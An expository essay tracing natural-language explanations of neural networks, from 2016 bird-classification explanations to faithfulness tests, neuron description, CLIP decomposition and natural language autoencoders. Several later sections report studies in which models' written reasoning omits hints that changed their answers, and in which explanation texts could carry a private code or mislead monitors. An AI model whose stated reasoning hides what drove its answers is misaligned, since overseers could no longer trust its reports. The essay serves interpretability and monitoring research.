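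This test would have suited PJ-X well, since a researcher can keep the picture and vary the question. For the driving system, Camburu and colleagues suggest creating contradictory explanations by swapping phrases such as "green light" and "red light." It would have been harder to generate realistic video that might lead the system to produce those explanations. The bird system takes no question, but label swapping had already made it describe one photograph in incompatible ways.

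### Do the answer and the reason depend on the same things?

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested versions of the language model T5 that they had trained to generate an answer together with an explanation. They reasoned that if the answer and explanation are connected inside the model, the same changes to the input should affect both.

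One experiment added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. On a dataset of common-sense questions, the answers and explanations both held up until the variance of the noise reached 15, and both had broken down at 20. If the answers had failed while the explanations stayed good, the two could not have been closely connected.

In another experiment, the researchers used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the answer. When they removed those words from the data and retrained the model, its explanations got worse by more than when they removed random words. Removing the words that mattered most for the explanations also made the answers less accurate.

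T5 passed both tests on three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues stress that a faithful model must pass such tests, but that passing them does not prove that a model is faithful.

The Berkeley researchers could have run versions of both tests. Adding noise would have shown little about the bird system because its classifier and generator share image features. Enough noise would ruin both the label and the sentence, whether the classifier relied on the bird's eye or the water. Comparing the parts of the image that mattered to the label with those that mattered to the sentence would have been more informative. If the classifier relied on the water, covering the lake should have a large effect on the label and a small effect on a sentence about the red eye. Wu and Mooney used a similar comparison in 2018 to train a system that explains answers to visual questions.

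### Explanations that help to predict the output

Hase and colleagues propose leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), a measure based on how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer, either a person or another model, predicts the output once from the input alone and once from the input and the explanation. The gain for an example is 1 if only the prediction with the explanation is right, −1 if only the prediction without it is right, and 0 otherwise.

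An explanation that simply restates the answer would produce a large gain. To control for this, the observer also tries to predict the output from the explanation alone. If the observer succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The score gives equal weight to the leaking and non-leaking groups:

LAS = ½ × (average gain with leaking explanations + average gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 100 explanations leak the answer and 10 do not. The leaking explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 35 points, from 60% to 95%. The others lower it by 10 points, from 50% to 40%. Overall accuracy rises by 31 points, but LAS is only ½ × (35 − 10) = 12.5.

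Hase and colleagues used T5 as the observer and found that it agreed moderately well with people who did the same task. On common-sense questions, human explanations had an LAS of 14.73 points, and the best model's explanations had 10.32. Another model scored −7.07, so by this measure its explanations hindered the observer more than they helped. BLEU, the word-matching score that several Berkeley papers used, did not correlate with LAS.

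People's ratings of the explanations did not follow LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. If this also holds for explanations of images, some of the favourable ratings for PJ-X may be due to how clearly its sentences revealed the answer.

Park and colleagues could have computed a similar score by changing their guessing test. Participants would have predicted PJ-X's answer with and without the explanation, and a separate group would have predicted it from the explanation alone. This would have controlled for leakage, but it would not have distinguished the eye classifier from the water classifier. "Because it has a red eye" helps an observer predict "western grebe" equally well for both classifiers. A high LAS shows that an explanation supports the output in a way an observer can follow, but the output may have had another cause.

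### Changing the input on purpose

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing whether an explanation names what caused the prediction. A program inserts words into the input until the model's prediction changes. Because the inserted words caused the change, the model's new explanation should mention at least one of them.

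In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly predicts that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. When the program changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly predicts a contradiction. But the reason it gives, "A man is not a tall person", does not mention the colour.

The highest failure rate came from a model trained on common-sense questions. The program found insertions that changed the model's prediction for 67.45% of the examples. For 87.54% of those, or 59.04% of all examples, it found at least one such insertion that the explanation left out. Atanasova and colleagues warn that this is not an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the program searches for failures and tests only explanations of changed predictions. An insertion may also act indirectly, for example by making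 the model rely on a different part of the original text.

Another test built a new input from the stated reasons. If those reasons were enough to produce the original prediction, the model should make the same prediction again. On a task of choosing which of two sentences defies common sense, one model failed this test in 40.3% of cases.

A researcher could have painted a red eye on a photograph of a similar bird and checked whether the label changed to "western grebe". If it did, a faithful explanation would have to mention the eye, not just the neck and beak. But mentioning the eye would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the label alone makes the bird generator likely to write "red eye". Changing the background from grass to water would be a better test. If that changed the label, a faithful explanation would have to mention the water, which the generator would rarely do because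 it learned from descriptions of birds.

Kim and colleagues could have combined causal filtering with the driving system's explanation generator. They could have masked one patch of the road scene at a time, rerun the controller to see which patches affected its output, and checked whether the explanation mentioned what was in those patches.

A researcher could have tested faithfulness even more directly by building something like the water classifier. They could have added a small coloured square to every training photograph of one species and trained a classifier until it relied on the square. A faithful explanation would then have had to mention the square. This was possible in 2016 and required no realistic image editing. The bird generator would almost certainly have failed, because none of its training sentences mentioned a square.

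Even an explanation that passes all these tests may not describe the model's internal process. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, since they do not examine the model's internals. This objection casts more doubt on passing results than on failing ones. If a change to the input alters the decision and the explanation doesn't mention it, the user has missed something that affected the decision, whatever happened inside the model.

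### Newer models that explain themselves

Current language models usually produce both the answer and the explanation with one network, whereas the Berkeley systems used a separate explanation generator. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. The written reasons can still leave out factors that affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The test follows the same logic as the one in which Atanasova and colleagues inserted words. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages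 may not apply to current ones.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might disclose ordinary influences more readily. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests on standard questions without hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

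*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that point the same way. In one comparison it cites, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison covered only one kind of hint. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits an important factor. By analogy, a bird classifier's explanation "because it has a red eye" could be true but still be a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour if the water in the image mattered just as much.

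*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test by Atanasova and colleagues to compare methods of generating explanations. A language model writes 20 different insertions for each example.

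## From justifying decisions to describing the inside of a network

Hendricks and colleagues ended the 2016 bird paper by predicting that future models would look "deeper" into networks and perhaps begin to explain their internal mechanism. Some systems now do this by writing a phrase about what a single neuron (a filter or other unit of the network) responds to. Others take the list of numbers at one point inside a language model and write a paragraph about what those numbers encode.

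The Berkeley work could have foreshadowed these systems by having the same idea, using the same method, or influencing the people who built them. Each possibility needs its own evidence, since two groups can arrive at the same method without reading each other's papers.

The idea of describing a network's internals appears in the 2016 paper mainly as an approach that Hendricks and colleagues did not take. Their example of an introspective explanation, the high activation of filter 2, is useless to a birdwatcher because it leaves out what filter 2 detects. A description of the internals would include this, for example that filter 2 responds to red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues described the bird instead. The idea also did not originate with their forecast, since other researchers had already spent years making pictures of what individual neurons respond to. The method is more closely connected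 to later work.

### A reward for being specific

The bird system's reward is p(C | s), the probability that a sentence classifier gives to the correct species C after reading the generated sentence s. By Bayes' rule,

p(C | s) = p(s | C) p(C) / p(s)

and taking logarithms gives

log p(C | s) = [log p(s | C) − log p(s)] + log p(C)

The part in brackets is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the sentence and the species. It is high when people use the sentence much more often for this species than for birds in general. The last term does not depend on the sentence, so for any one photograph, the sentence with the highest reward also has the highest PMI.

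Suppose people write "black bird with a pointy beak" for 5% of bronzed cowbirds and 2% of all birds, and "black bird with a red eye" for 1% of bronzed cowbirds and 0.01% of all birds. With 200 equally common species, the reward for the first sentence is (0.05 / 0.02) / 200 = 0.0125. The reward for the second is (0.01 / 0.0001) / 200 = 0.5, although people write it less often for cowbirds.

In practice the match with PMI is only approximate, because the reward comes from a trained classifier that often gets the species wrong. Training also averages the probability rather than its logarithm, which changes how much each sentence counts but not which one ranks highest.

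### Choosing words for a neuron

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used PMI to describe neurons in vision networks. Their program, MILAN, finds the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and marks the regions where the neuron is active. It then searches for a description d that has high PMI with this set of regions, E:

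PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

A captioning network estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d to the image regions E. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. Both learned from about 60,000 human descriptions, three for each of some 20,000 neurons.

Pure PMI tends to produce garbled text, because common words such as "the" lower the score. Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduced the weight of the second term:

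score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

They applied this score only to the 50 or so candidates that the captioning network already considered likely. The formula can be rearranged as

score(d) = (1 − λ) log p(d | E) + λ PMI(d; E)

so four-fifths of the weight goes to what a person would probably say and one-fifth to how specific it is. The 2016 training objective combines the same two ingredients, but the bird system uses them to train its generator, whereas MILAN uses them to choose among finished candidates.

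One neuron in the MILAN paper is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | PMI | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green grass" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 | −1.52 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 4.79 | −1.29 |
| "grass animals grass" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 6.91 | −5.99 |

An ordinary captioning system would output "green grass", the most probable description. Ranking by PMI alone would put the garbled phrase first. The weighted score is highest for the description that is both fluent and specific.

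Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four networks whose neurons it had not seen in training, scoring its descriptions from 0 to 1 by how close they were in meaning to human ones. MILAN scored higher than ordinary captioning on all four, by 0.01 to 0.08. It also made some odd mistakes, such as labelling one neuron "noodle dishes" when a person had seen yellow and green animals, food and instruments, and another "athletes" when the highlighted regions showed the crowd.

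Agreement with human descriptions is again a measure of plausibility. Hernandez and colleagues ran a stronger test on a classifier trained on pictures, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner. When they printed random class names on the test pictures, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide how many neurons to delete. When they decided without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

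The bird papers have no comparable result, in which a description of the network leads to a change in it that works as expected. MILAN still learns its wording from people's descriptions of pictures, but the neuron determines which pictures it describes. If one classifier has a neuron for water where another has one for red eyes, MILAN starts from different images for each and will probably write different descriptions.

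### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron should let someone predict when the neuron will be active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used this idea to score descriptions. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) outline in *Automated Interpretability*, one model, the explainer, reads pieces of text together with the neuron's activation on each word and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word. The score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

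In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported results for all 307,200 neurons it examined in GPT-2, an older language model, using descriptions written by GPT-4. Just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found a precision of only 0.64 even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained, meaning that a neuron was active about two-thirds of the time when its description implied it would be.

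Like the sentence classifier of 2016, the simulator is a second network that has to recover something from the text, so vague text scores badly. The simulator has to recover what the neuron does rather than the bird's species.

The bird generator also turned activations into words, but it was trained to match human text about the photograph. "Red eye" could therefore earn the same reward whether the classifier relied on the grebe's eye or on the water. A simulator could help distinguish these two classifiers by using the phrase to predict, on new photographs, the activation of the neuron that contributed most to each classifier's grebe score. Its predictions would be accurate for the eye neuron and poor for the water neuron.

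Vision researchers have since adopted this test. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used an image-text model as the simulator and found that earlier descriptions of vision neurons, including MILAN's, performed poorly. One difficulty is that a neuron can have several roles, and a short phrase may cover only one.

Even a description with a perfect score would not explain why the network made a decision. OpenAI notes that its descriptions relate a neuron's activity to the input and do not cover how the neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron might respond only to red eyes, yet contribute nothing to the answer "western grebe".

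### Translating messages between networks

Colleagues of the Berkeley researchers who worked on birds were already trying to put a network's internal signals into words. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, both networks see two birds and one has to tell the other which bird is the target. In another, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The networks invent their own code, which the paper calls "neuralese".

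Nobody had a set of neuralese messages with English translations. Andreas and colleagues therefore defined two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the sender sees. To translate a message z, their program looks for the English phrase z′ that minimises the average of

Σ p(x | z) log [p(x | z) / p(x | z′)]

over the situations in which the message might occur, where x stands for what the sender might be seeing. If a message makes the listener 90% confident that the target is the bird on the left, and "red bird" does the same, the sum is zero. If "small bird" leaves the listener at 50%, the sum is 0.37, and "red bird" is the better translation.

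Andreas and colleagues point out that the obvious alternative, choosing the phrase people use most often in the situations where the message occurs, can favour a common phrase whether or not it is informative. Ordinary captioning has the same weakness, which the 2016 reward and MILAN's score were both meant to correct.

Andreas and colleagues also considered judging a translation by whether it makes the listener act correctly, but rejected this as the sole test. Suppose one language has a word for "hexagon" and another can say only "few sides" or "many sides". If the listener has to report whether the shape is large, and the hexagon is the same size as the shapes with few sides, then translating "hexagon" as "few sides" leads the listener to act correctly but believe something false about the shape. Andreas and colleagues preferred "many sides" because they wanted users to form true beliefs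 about how a system works.

Translation by matching beliefs did best in both the bird game and a game with colours. In the driving game, which was harder, a simulated human listener given the translated messages chose the sender's true situation from two options 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for the most common phrase. The program was also limited to a fixed list of phrases. Still, it aimed to express what the network's message conveyed, which is closer to the forecast of 2016 than anything in the Berkeley papers on visual explanations.

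### Labelling the parts of CLIP

Later work at Berkeley used language to describe the inside of vision models more directly. CLIP converts images and sentences into lists of numbers in a shared space, so that the list for a photograph of a dog is close to the list for the words "a photo of a dog". It classifies an image by comparing the image's list with the list for each class name.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that CLIP's list of numbers for an image is a sum of contributions from the model's parts. Most of the direct contribution comes from attention heads in the last four attention layers. An attention head gathers information from across the image and adds its own list of numbers to the total. These lists lie in the same space as CLIP's lists for sentences, so a program can compare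 them with text.

The TextSpan algorithm starts with 3,498 sentences, most of them from ChatGPT. For each head, it finds the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images. It subtracts that direction and repeats the search on what remains. For one head, the top sentences were all about shapes, such as "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval". Other heads specialised in colours, numbers of objects or places.

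To check how much of the model these sentences capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with the part that 60 sentences could express, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%.

They also tried to correct a classifier that relies on the background. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of birds from the same photo collection as the 2016 work, pasted onto scenes of land or water, so some waterbirds appear on land. In an invented example, the head for shapes adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and the head for places subtracts 3, giving a total of −1 and a wrong answer. Replacing the contribution of the head for places with its average, say 0, raises the total to 2 and corrects the answer.

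Gandelsman and colleagues read the sentences for each head, picked out the heads concerned with places, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages. In one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In a larger version, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. Many heads had no clear role, and the method leaves out indirect effects, in which one part of the network changes what a later part does. Within those limits, the sentences revealed a dependence on the background that the bird explanations of 2016 could not describe.

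### Differences between sets, and questions about activations

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), which Trevor Darrell co-wrote, has more in common with the bird papers. It introduces VisDiff, a program that describes how two sets of images differ. A language model proposes differences based on captions of the images, and CLIP ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two sets. According to *ImageSet2Text* (2025), VisDiff scored 0.88 on the easy part of a 150-pair benchmark when only its top proposal counted, and 0.99 when any of its top five could count.

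Like the 2016 reward, VisDiff aims for class relevance, but it works on any two sets of images and doesn't need a fixed list of species. It describes a network's internals only when someone uses a network to choose the sets, for example by comparing images that activate a neuron with images that do not.

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, does read a network's internals, by training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the researchers first prompt the target model in a way that sets up an attribute, such as a goal or a persona, and record the activations. They then train a second model to answer questions about that attribute from the activations alone. In one training example, a user asks an assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the correct answer to a question about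 the assistant's behaviour mentions such paradoxes.

LatentQA is quite close in form to the bird generator. Both take activations as input and are trained by comparing their output with text from an outside source, which in LatentQA is another language model that is given the prompt. But LatentQA's answers concern something the researchers deliberately put into the target model, not just what a person would say about a picture.

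*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends LatentQA to a wider range of training tasks, so that one model can answer arbitrary questions about activations. Such a model can still infer a plausible answer from the question instead of the activations, much as the bird generator could write "red belly" because it had received the label "painted bunting".

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for correct answers. Their system, developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives h, the list of numbers at one point in a target model, and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training minimises the average of

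‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original list and the reconstruction, AR(z).

Like the bird generator, the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a reward that depends on what a second network recovers from its text. But that text has to convey far more information than a bird explanation does. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits, while h contains thousands of numbers.

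The 2016 sentence classifier stayed fixed while the generator learned, but in the autoencoder both models learn together, so they could develop a private code. In some early runs without a suitable starting point, the text was garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the finished texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

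They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it is perfect. The initial summaries scored 0.3–0.4, and full training on three Claude models raised this to 0.6–0.8.

One experiment tested whether the verbaliser's text describes something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to complete the couplet. At the end of that first line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the text to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse"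 or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) changed the activations and checked whether the verbaliser's text changed to match. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the verbaliser describe the result. Across four models, the text named the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. This is good evidence that the text depends on the activations, and the bird explanations lacked evidence of this kind.

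The texts nevertheless contain many false statements. The verbaliser's text for a passage about Korean history referred to a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The variance score does not measure whether claims are true because it compares lists of numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

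In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. If the verbaliser wrote "eye" for activations that encode water and vice versa, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the score would be unchanged but every reader would be misled.

Denamganaï also tested how useful the texts are in practice by having programs read them and try to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones. A program with no relevant evidence would score 0%, and a perfect ranking would score 100%. When the false accounts described other conversations, programs that read the texts for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 58% and 74%. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model scored 12% when it read the texts and at least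 92% when it read the conversation itself.

Denamganaï attributes this problem to the training, which compares each reconstruction with a single target and never requires the text to rule out a close alternative. The 2016 reward did include alternatives, since the correct species competed with 199 others. But it compared species rather than true and false sentences about a photograph, so it would not have solved the problem either.

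Denamganaï also tested whether the autoencoders' texts give the reason for a model's decision. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the texts never mentioned the hint. A text can therefore describe much of what an activation contains and still leave out what caused the answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), other researchers test whether the texts reveal things a model cannot or will not state, such as the age of a blog's author.

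### Whom the later papers cite

*Translating Neuralese* is the clearest connection between the bird papers and descriptions of a network's internals. In it, Andreas and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as one of several approaches to interpreting networks, use the same bird photographs and sentences, and thank Hendricks for help with the dataset. Andreas later moved to MIT and co-wrote the MILAN paper.

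That paper cites Berkeley's 2016 bird explanations, the phrase-critic and PJ-X for contrast, as work that explains individual decisions but does not help interpret a model as a whole. For its use of PMI, it cites other research on language generation. It also cites a 2015 captioning paper that Hendricks and Darrell co-wrote, which describes the network that the bird generator extended. Some of the resemblance between the two systems may come from their shared background in captioning.

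After MILAN, the citation evidence linking the Berkeley papers to later work is weak. Gandelsman and colleagues cite MILAN but none of the Berkeley papers on visual explanations. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) cites both the 2016 bird paper and the CLIP work, but this shows only that later readers saw both as relevant.

No available evidence shows that the Berkeley work influenced OpenAI's method. The OpenAI paper's statement of contributions credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with the simulation and scoring. Neither that statement nor the acknowledgements name any of the researchers behind the Berkeley vision papers.

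In their paper on natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also discuss none of the Berkeley work on explaining vision models, though they do discuss LatentQA and other work on language models. They report that two other researchers proposed a similar design in 2023, and that a third, Chalnev, developed one independently. If several people can arrive at this design separately, its resemblance to the 2016 reward is weak evidence that the Berkeley work influenced it.

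The two lines of work are loosely linked through people. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the CLIP and LatentQA papers, worked with Darrell on VisDiff, and later wrote with Andreas about training language models to explain their own computations. These collaborations show that the researchers knew one another's work, but not that any particular method came from the bird papers.
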